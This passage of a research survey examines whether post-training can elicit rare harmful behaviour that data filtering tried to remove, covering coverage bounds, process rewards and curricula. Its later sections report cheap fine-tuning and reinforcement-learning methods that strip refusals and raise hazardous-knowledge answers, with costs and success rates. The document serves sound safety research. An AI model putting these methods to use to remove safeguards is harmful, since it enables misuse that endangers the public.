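Both $K$ terms measure, on a logarithmic scale, how many different models the class contains. The fine count treats models as different even if they differ only slightly, while the coarse count does so only if their probabilities differ by a factor that grows with $N$. Unlike the divergence, neither term has to grow with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues show that neither term can be dropped in general.

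The toy model with one adjustable probability shows that the bound does not guarantee coverage of a particular rare event. If the training set happens to lack an event of chance $p$, the KL divergence is infinite but the coverage profile is only $p$, because the event is the only thing the model misses. A gap of one in a thousand is harmless for most purposes, but it means total failure for someone whose goal is that event.

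The same toy model gives a rough idea of what partial filtering achieves. With ten expected occurrences in the training set, the fitted probability is at least half the true one about 97% of the time. Deleting nine out of ten occurrences lowers the fitted probability roughly tenfold, so a search takes ten times as many draws. Deleting 99.9% of the occurrences in a much larger corpus makes the search a thousand times longer. The event becomes impossible to draw only when every occurrence is deleted. A real language model generalises, so removing the last occurrence won't have such an abrupt effect, but the toy model suggests that a filter that misses a small fraction of occurrences only lengthens the search by a fixed factor.

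A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many documents to remove. If a behaviour makes up a share $q$ of the source, the guarantee for that behaviour is weaker by a factor of $1/q$, so it applies only if the number of instances of the behaviour in the corpus exceeds the complexity of the model class. Standard measures of complexity are very large for a network with billions of parameters, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are conservative. With fewer instances the guarantee no longer applies, but the model may still have learned the behaviour.

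Their experiments show that further training can also reduce coverage. Small transformers had to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had eight middle layers of four nodes, and in most layers only one node led onward. Two layers had two such nodes, so each graph had four valid paths, but the training data showed only one. In 90% of the graphs used for fine-tuning, a rule about odd and even numbers determined which path was shown, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The graphs contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too difficult for the model to learn.

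During training, the divergence from the data fell steadily, while coverage improved and then deteriorated. In a simplified case, a model that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart might give each rule's path a probability of one half. Its divergence is then 0.69 nats, and finding the right path takes two draws on average. If the probabilities shift to 90% and 10%, matching how common each kind of graph is in the data, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats, but finding the right path for the rarer kind now takes ten draws on average. In the experiment, the coverage profile predicted the success of best-of-N better than the divergence did when $N$ was large.

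Heavy training on benign text could in the same way make a rare harmful behaviour rarer while the average loss improves. In the simplified calculation, finding the behaviour then takes five times as much search, which would not stop anyone. The protection applies only to the final model. If a developer publishes earlier checkpoints, a fine-tuner can start from whichever covers the behaviour best, and Chen and colleagues describe a tournament between checkpoints that selects for coverage.

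### Few scored responses, many samples

Reinforcement learning has two costs that best-of-N lumps together, since a learner must draw responses and must also have them scored. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. Their learner seeks the best reward after a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal policy for that objective multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

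$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Let $C_{\text{cov}}$ be the largest ratio between this policy and the base model, and let $R_{\max}$ be the highest reward. In the worst case, the number of responses that any learner of the kind they study must draw is at least of order

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

The formal theorem sets $R_{\max} = 1$, has half this exponent and requires high-dimensional features. A learner can avoid its bound only by getting scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses.

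In the proof, a single prompt has one high-reward response that the learner must find, as if only one exact quotation earned the reward. The learner can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts. It can also sample from altered versions of the model, but the response becomes common only when the alteration is in nearly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature space.

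A strong penalty makes the exponential term in the formula small, but it also makes the ideal policy produce the rewarded behaviour less often. It therefore doesn't get around the base model's poor coverage when the goal is to produce the behaviour reliably. Take a response with base probability one in a billion that earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000, but the ideal policy gives the response only about once in 45,000 attempts. For the ideal policy to give it half the time, $\beta$ must be about 0.048, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is then half a billion.

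The number of responses that need scoring can be far smaller than the number sampled. Foster and colleagues assume that the model represents each response as a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and that a weighted sum of these predicts differences in reward. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model and has a pair scored only when its features differ in a way that earlier scored pairs do not cover, so the set of scored pairs stays small however long the sampling goes on. The algorithm then fits a reward model, uses it to select promising responses from further samples, has those scored and repeats the process. The number of samples it needs grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the number of scores does not and depends on $d$ and the desired accuracy.

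Poor coverage is therefore a computational barrier in this setting, not an informational one. The scores contain enough information to identify a good policy, but finding the response that policy should favour takes a long search. The difference matters to a defender because computing gets cheaper every year and a long search can run on many machines at once. More computing doesn't reduce an informational barrier, such as the missing actions in an offline dataset.

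Even an algorithm designed to use few scores is not guaranteed to be practical for goals whose success only a laboratory can check. The number of scored responses its guarantee requires grows with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. For a model with 4,096 features, $d^2$ is about 17 million, and other factors raise the number further. No laboratory could run that many experiments. Fewer would be enough if a handful of features determined the reward, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that for a laboratory protocol.

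The theorem's learner also has less access than a person with downloaded weights. It gets a response's features only when a model produces that response. Someone with the weights can compute the features and probability of any text and follow gradients. The lower bound doesn't rule out shortcuts that use this access.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but a fine-tuner usually wants a model that succeeds on the first attempt, including on new prompts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses how many reward queries that takes. In its setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of $H$ tokens with $k$ options for each. Training adjusts only the weights that turn the model's fixed features into probabilities. Some choice of those weights scores the correct next token higher than any other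 by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

Their central quantity is the likelihood quantile. Given a base model $q$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, it is

$$Q_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{\alpha : \Pr_x\left[q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\right] \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the correct response. Apart from a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, the model gives the correct response with a probability of at least about $Q_q(\varepsilon)$. In the example with 100 questions, the quantile for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ is at least 1 in 1,000, while for $\varepsilon = 2\%$ it is one in a billion, because the three hard questions now count. This is the coverage profile read in the other direction: it starts from a tolerable failure rate and gives the search cost, where the profile starts from a search cost and gives the failure rate.

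With outcome rewards, a variant of policy gradient reaches an average error of $\varepsilon$ after roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q_q(\varepsilon)},\, k^H\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries. The term $k^H$ is the cost of ignoring the base model and guessing at random. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the base model gives correct responses a reasonable probability on nearly all prompts, training is cheap. If the fine-tuner insists on the prompts where the model does no better than chance, the cost grows exponentially with the length of the response.

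They also show that for some distributions, outcome rewards add little however the model is pretrained. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples, any pretraining method leaves the quantile at the level of random guessing, so the model gives correct answers no useful extra probability. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pretraining already achieves the error $\varepsilon$ by itself.

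In a synthetic experiment, policy gradient training with outcome rewards failed to teach a model correct responses that it had almost no chance of producing after pretraining. The responses had 128 tokens with 32 options each, and the prompts fell into 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ in four clusters. The researchers then trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 responses each, but the average probability in those four clusters stayed at about zero. Each cluster received about 128,000 attempts, far too few to expect a success with a chance of one in a trillion. The model improved on clusters where it started with some chance of success, but this improvement didn't carry over to the other four.

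The evidence from a real language model is weaker. The experiment compared Qwen3-8B, which has had further training for reasoning, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model did better over most of the range, but both had an estimated quantile of zero on the hardest problems. Each estimate comes from 64 responses per problem, so a success rate of 1% would often be estimated as zero. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens, which could remove some correct solutions. The results are compatible with a barrier, but they can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a hundred.

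Process rewards greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In the paper's version, the learner can check after each token whether the response is correct so far. It tries tokens at one position until one passes and then moves on to the next, so the number of queries depends on the model's chance of getting the next token right after a correct beginning. That chance is $1/k$ even for a model that guesses at random, so the number of queries grows with $kH$ instead of $k^H$. With the sizes in the experiment, that is 4,096 instead of about $10^{192}$. Process rewards raised the average probability in the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed.

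A person with such a checker hardly needs the model, because they could find the answer by trying all 32 tokens at each of the 128 positions. Real process rewards check larger units, such as a line of a proof or a stage of a task. Even a few of these checks greatly reduce the sampling needed. The table shows how much sampling it takes to find a success that the base model produces once in a trillion attempts, if the difficulty is spread evenly over the stages and the search can restart from the last stage that passed.

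| Stages, each with a check | Chance of passing a stage | Average draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 600 |

A single check at the halfway point reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of 500,000. Whether fine-tuning can reach a harmful goal may therefore depend less on the base model's chance of complete success than on whether somebody can recognise partial success. To recognise it in an untried laboratory procedure, somebody would have to carry out each step.

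A saving of this kind is sometimes possible without outside feedback. Foster and colleagues show that if the ideal policy has a suitably simple token-by-token form, a learner that explores step by step from partial responses needs only token-level coverage. The assumption is strong, but the result means that a low probability for the whole response doesn't determine, even in theory, whether later training can reach it.

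### When training destroys the coverage it needs

Reinforcement learning may fail to use good coverage in the base model. A policy-gradient method samples from the model as it changes, whereas best-of-N always samples from the base model. Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem in which the base model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best response. But REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. They call this coverage collapse. Average reward rises the whole time, so the training curve would show steady progress followed by a long plateau.

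REINFORCE can make a model's best response less likely, because a common response gains more from each update than a rare one with a slightly higher reward. Suppose a model gives the best response, with reward 1, with probability 0.2, a decent response with reward 0.95 with probability 0.7, and a useless one with reward 0 with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.865. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The best response gains $0.2 \times 0.135 = 0.027$ and the decent one gains $0.7 \times 0.085 = 0.060$. After the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, the best response is slightly less likely than before, although the average reward has risen.

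A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak to let the model improve enough, and a weak penalty noticeably counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

Huang and colleagues prove that a different use of the penalty does work. The fine-tuner applies a strong penalty but regularly resets the reference policy to the current model, so that each round makes a small, safe improvement on the last. If every round were solved exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

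$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta r(x,y)}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The best responses then become more likely in every round. With rounds solved approximately but accurately enough, the model keeps at least half of the base model's probability of giving a best response, on most prompts, throughout training.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the average amount of search required under the base model. For simplified versions of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the number of samples grows in proportion to the amount of search itself. Resets therefore preserve the base model's coverage but do not make up for coverage it lacks.

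Coverage collapse offers little protection against misuse. Published training methods for the DeepSeek and Kimi models already reset the reference policy, and anyone can copy them. A fine-tuner can also avoid the collapse by sampling many responses from the base model and using the good ones for supervised training. The example above depends on a decent alternative that earns partial credit. If responses only pass or fail, an exact REINFORCE update on a single prompt raises the score of every passing response and lowers the score of every failing one, so the chance of passing can't fall.

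### Using the bounds to judge misuse

A developer can't cite these lower bounds to show that a particular harmful goal is out of reach. Each bound shows only that some reward, or some combination of features and prompts, is hard at a given level of coverage. A particular harmful reward could be much easier because it accepts many different responses, gives credit for partial success or resembles tasks the model already performs. The upper bounds don't depend on choosing a worst case. If the model gives a harmful response once in a thousand attempts, best-of-N will find it if N is large enough.

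Direct measurement can supply some of what the theorems leave out, but sampling cannot rule out rare successes. If a developer draws 10,000 responses and none succeeds, the success rate is below about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence. A determined fine-tuner could search further than the developer tested. The developer can estimate the probability of much rarer texts by multiplying their token probabilities, but only for wordings they thought to check.

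The fine-tuner also chooses the prompts. Chen and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and later training, and say that without this assumption an extra term is needed for the mismatch. The mismatch can help an attacker, because a prompt that includes an outline, a worked example or a textbook passage may make a rare response common. For reasoning tasks, the coverage profile measures coverage of the whole response, while the reward may depend only on the final answer, so a model can cover the answer well even if it covers any one chain of reasoning poorly.

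The mathematical models are simpler than real networks in ways that affect the conclusion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu and Foster and colleagues keep the features fixed, as do Huang and colleagues in their full convergence results. Fine-tuning a real network can change its features, so practice on easy problems may raise the probability of solving hard ones. A fine-tuner could therefore start with simple versions of a task and increase the difficulty once the model succeeds. The worst cases in the theory rule out such a curriculum, but no one has shown that harmful tasks resemble those cases. Conversely, real training is noisy and may fail where the upper bounds imply success.

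Supervised demonstrations avoid the barrier. In their analysis of policy gradient, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let the training responses come from any source, and the amount of training needed depends on how often that source gives the correct response. A written demonstration gives it with probability 1, so supervised training is a special case of their result. Its error is about $1/(\gamma^2 T)$ after $T$ examples, whatever probability the base model gave the demonstrated answers. Pretraining still affects this error through the margin $\gamma$, which depends on the model's features.

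A fine-tuner can combine supervised training with reinforcement learning, and the demonstrations needn't be complete or correct in every detail. If supervised training on related examples raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in a thousand, reinforcement learning can then find a success with a millionth of the original search. The lower bounds describe the difficulty best when a person could recognise the result they want but couldn't write it, outline it or check it in parts.

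## Teaching a language model a chosen quotation by reinforcement learning

The lower bounds for training with outcome rewards describe worst cases, and real networks may do better. To test this, researchers need a behaviour whose starting probability they can measure and change. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses reciting a line from a film.

### One sentence, four models

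The target is the line from *Forrest Gump* that begins "life is like a box of chocolates", in lower case and without punctuation. The researchers prepared two altered versions of each of four Qwen models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the "raised" version, they fine-tuned the model on film lines, a fifth of which were the target. For the "suppressed" version, they fine-tuned it in the opposite direction, which made the target less likely. This changes the model's coverage without changing the pretraining corpus.

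Reinforcement learning then used an outcome reward. A response containing the exact line scored between 0.5 and 1, with deductions for extra text, and any other response scored 0. The table shows how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after this training.

| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
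| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every version with a starting rate above 3% ended above 92%, and every version that started at zero stayed at zero. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved quickly. The paper describes the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure, although its final rate of 10% is about 20 times its starting rate. Model size was a poor predictor of coverage, since the largest model never produced the line but an older, slightly smaller one did.

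Written demonstrations got Qwen3-8B past the barrier. Supervised fine-tuning took it from zero to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then took it to 100%.

### Why 3.5% was enough and 0.5% was not

If each training step draws 64 responses from a model with a starting success rate of $p$, the chance that none of them succeeds is $(1-p)^{64}$.

| Starting rate | Average successes per step | Chance of none | Draws for a 90% chance of at least one |
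|---|---|---|---|
| 3.52% (Qwen2-7B) | 2.3 | 10% | 64 |
| 0.48% (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.31 | 73% | about 480 |
| 0.03% | 0.02 | 98% | about 7,700 |

The last row is roughly the highest rate that Qwen3-8B's 10,000 failures leave plausible, and its true rate could be far lower.

At a success rate of 3.52%, nearly every step has a success to reinforce. Each success makes the next one likelier, which explains why a plateau can end in a rapid climb. At 0.48%, most steps have no success to reinforce, but a hundred steps would still yield about 31 successes. That is more consistent with a model that improved to 10% than with one that never received a reward.

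The threshold therefore depends on how many responses are sampled per step. Qwen3-1.7B would need about 480 per step to produce a success as often as Qwen2-7B does with 64. Sampling seven or eight times as many responses takes little compute for a model this small.

Factors other than the starting rate also matter. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one math competition problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the film line. Training with an outcome reward raised its success rate to only 10.2%.

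### What partial credit changed

The researchers repeated both experiments with rewards for getting close. For the film line, they used

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character edits that would turn the response into the target and $n$ is the length of the longer text. Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. One possible reason is that the target has only 68 characters, so a response of 680 characters can't earn more than 0.1 whatever it contains, and a model that starts with long responses gets little guidance. Partial credit has a cost as well. A response with one wrong letter earns about 0.99, which leaves little incentive to fix it, and the raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced fewer exact matches than with the outcome reward.

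For the mathematics problem, a second language model checked each solution for five milestones and gave more reward for later ones. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, and some solutions took a different route from the researchers' demonstration. A suppressed version of the model never got the right answer, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. The reward scheme gave 0.6 for a particular near miss, an answer that counts one solution twice, so the model may have converged on that answer.

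In the paper, partial credit worked well for models that already succeeded in 0.5% or 4% of attempts, but no model that started at zero ever produced the exact target. The milestones for partial credit also came from people who knew how to solve the problem. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the base model has a vanishingly small chance of producing.

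### Do base models catch up?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If training only makes rare successes common, the trained model should score higher at $k=1$, and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows.

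In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models caught up with their trained versions and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

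| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Because a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the answer, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one set of school-level questions. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

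By contrast, a model given supervised training on a stronger model's written solutions outscored its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using the same base model and training set. On one science benchmark, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with a single attempt and supervised training scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts supervised training led with 66.9% to reinforcement learning's 55.2%.

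*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. Under tight limits on response length, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer in time, rather than from solving harder problems. Yang also counted the problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, these added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five still counted after Yang sampled more answers and read them.

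### Longer training and better rewards

Most of these runs were short, so the limit might come from too little training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems for about 16,000 GPU hours, resetting the reference policy during training. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

First-attempt scores, however, can't show whether training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Wu and colleagues compared models from the same series with their starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The later version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within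 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training therefore made some new problems solvable, but the model lost more than it gained. The losses give a defender little protection, because a hostile fine-tuner cares about one goal and can use the original model for everything else.

Stronger evidence of new ability comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test set and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap between them shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

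In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, so that no solutions could appear in any corpus. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This alone produced almost no fully correct programs, but it gave the model a better starting point for training with the pass-or-fail reward. After about 450 more steps of near-zero success, the model rapidly improved to almost 100%.

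Such a long plateau is plausible, since each step drew 768 responses and, if one program in 10,000 was fully correct, a success would appear only about once every 13 steps. The same method failed on a harder puzzle family, where the rate of full success stayed at zero. Partial credit also failed to help in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), where models had to combine program operations and two denser rewards brought no detectable gain. More supervised examples did improve results.

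A fine-tuner can also combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in which a stronger model wrote solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the trained model's ability, and reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, though the models could no longer solve about 38 others.

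### Joining skills the model already has

These results may conflict less than they seem, because the models started with different abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two things before training: how often the model completes the whole task, and how well it performs each part when told which part to do. A model that sometimes completes the task should become more reliable with training. A model that has mastered the parts but never combines them may need help combining them, and one that lacks a part has to learn it first.

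Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Each problem required a chain of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three, rewarding only fully correct work. The table gives first-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning.

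| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

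After separate training, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly, yet none solved a single test chain in 9,600 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma did learn because, as Qu found in the training logs, it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning began. That may be only one success in about 20,000 attempts, but it was enough here, probably because a procedure that works on one string works on all of them.

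Testing parts in isolation can understate what a model can do. The models trained on F and then on 300 chains failed almost every direct request to perform G, but they used G correctly inside some complete solutions.

In other experiments, models combined skills without examples of the particular combination. Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the other's output. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. On pairs of complications it had never seen together, its score rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It made almost no progress on problems that required a new idea, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

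### Harmful goals made of benign skills

Suppose every step of a harmful task has ordinary uses, and a developer has removed all the documents that join the steps together. None of these experiments used such a task, but they suggest different ways to judge it.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the developer should check whether the base model completes the task at least once in a few hundred attempts. Testing only one attempt per question would be badly misleading. In their experiment, the base model solved 10% of the problems on the first attempt but 69% with enough attempts, and training raised first-attempt success to 28%. Training that adds no new ability can still be dangerous if it makes a rare success reliable, especially when the user can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

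The results of Sun and colleagues mean that a model's failure in all 128 attempts at a harmful task offers limited reassurance that fine-tuning cannot teach it the task, if the fine-tuner can score partial progress. They gave partial credit by running programs against test cases, so the concern applies most directly to harmful software.

Qu's experiment gives the developer some reason for optimism, because mastering the parts was not enough for two of the three models. But 100 examples that joined the parts removed this obstacle. Someone who knows the harmful procedure could write such examples. Others might try examples of harmless tasks that join steps in a similar way. Sun and colleagues' success with unseen pairs makes it plausible that the harmless examples would work for code, where joining two skills can mean merging two modules. This is less plausible for tasks where the hard part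 is knowing which steps to choose.

Qu also proposes a measurement that would suit this problem. The tester gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and records how often it finishes the rest. If a model that had been failing often succeeds after two or three steps of help, removing the documents provided very little protection. A developer would have to run this test on the model it plans to release, because the evidence so far comes mostly from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may combine skills more easily.

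## How a few examples remove a model's refusals

Refusal training changes only how a model responds to certain requests, so the model has often already learned the behavior a hostile fine-tuner wants, and the fine-tuner only has to restore it. Experiments since 2023 show that this takes very little training.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether these models would still refuse harmful requests after further training. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other requests in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table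 shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama 2 took five weight updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so both models had generalised from a few requests to most others.

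Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning may erase the models' refusal behavior, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. A customer with no bad intentions could therefore weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

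### Refusal removal in 2025 and 2026

Both of those models are now old, and OpenAI shut down customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026. Newer open-weight models have proved no more resistant. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added protection against tampering. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This excludes models that comply but are no longer useful, such as a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

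For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93. The 21 models included base models, which had no further training after pretraining. Among the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both the base models and those trained further averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across malicious attacks, so refusal training had made little difference to how harmful a model became after an attack. Some smaller Qwen3 models scored slightly lower than their base versions. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84.

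Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original repositories of such models and 8,164 redistributed copies. It also cites Sokhansanj's 2025 survey of 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, using the same harmful requests and similar computing time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column is accuracy on questions that require hazardous expert knowledge. The researchers reworded these questions to make the malicious purpose explicit.

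| Training | Harmful responses | School mathematics | Hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, mild | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, strong | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

The reinforcement learning run took 50 minutes on two GPUs. It probably preserved more ability than supervised training because it reinforces the model's own responses instead of training the model to imitate text from another source. The rise in the last column is unlikely to come from new knowledge, since the reward measured only how harmful a response was. The model had probably learned many of the answers in pretraining and had been refusing to give them.

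Customers of a commercial service can also remove a model's refusals. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) did so in *Bait*, using Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, for as little as $20. Training raised GPT-OSS-20B's average harmfulness, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 0.25 to 79.2 on one benchmark, from 0.17 to 67.7 on another and from 5.3 to 53.0 on a third. The reward scored only the final answer, but the model's written reasoning also changed from planning a refusal to planning compliance.

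### Abilities that survive under a wrapper

One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its abilities but leaves the abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using tasks simple enough to trace inside a network. They pretrained small transformers to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model that could already count *a* could get the right answer by adding one.

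Jain and colleagues call a small addition of this kind a wrapper, and they looked for it in three ways. The first was pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the models worse at counting b's. The second was probing, which uses a simple linear model to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. The probe could usually still find the number of a's, although the fine-tuned model no longer reported it. The exceptions were models that had rarely practised counting b's in pretraining and were fine-tuned at a higher learning rate.

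In the third test, revival, Jain and colleagues trained the models to count a again and compared them with a model that had started from counting b. Models with plenty of earlier practice at counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while the comparison model took 4,500. But the pruning and probing evidence for a wrapper comes mainly from models with little such practice, and these took about 3,000 steps to recover, only about a third fewer than the comparison model.

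The revival test was repeated with models that write children's stories. These models were trained first not to write plot twists and then to write them again. The table compares two versions that had mostly stopped writing twists with a model whose pretraining data contained none.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
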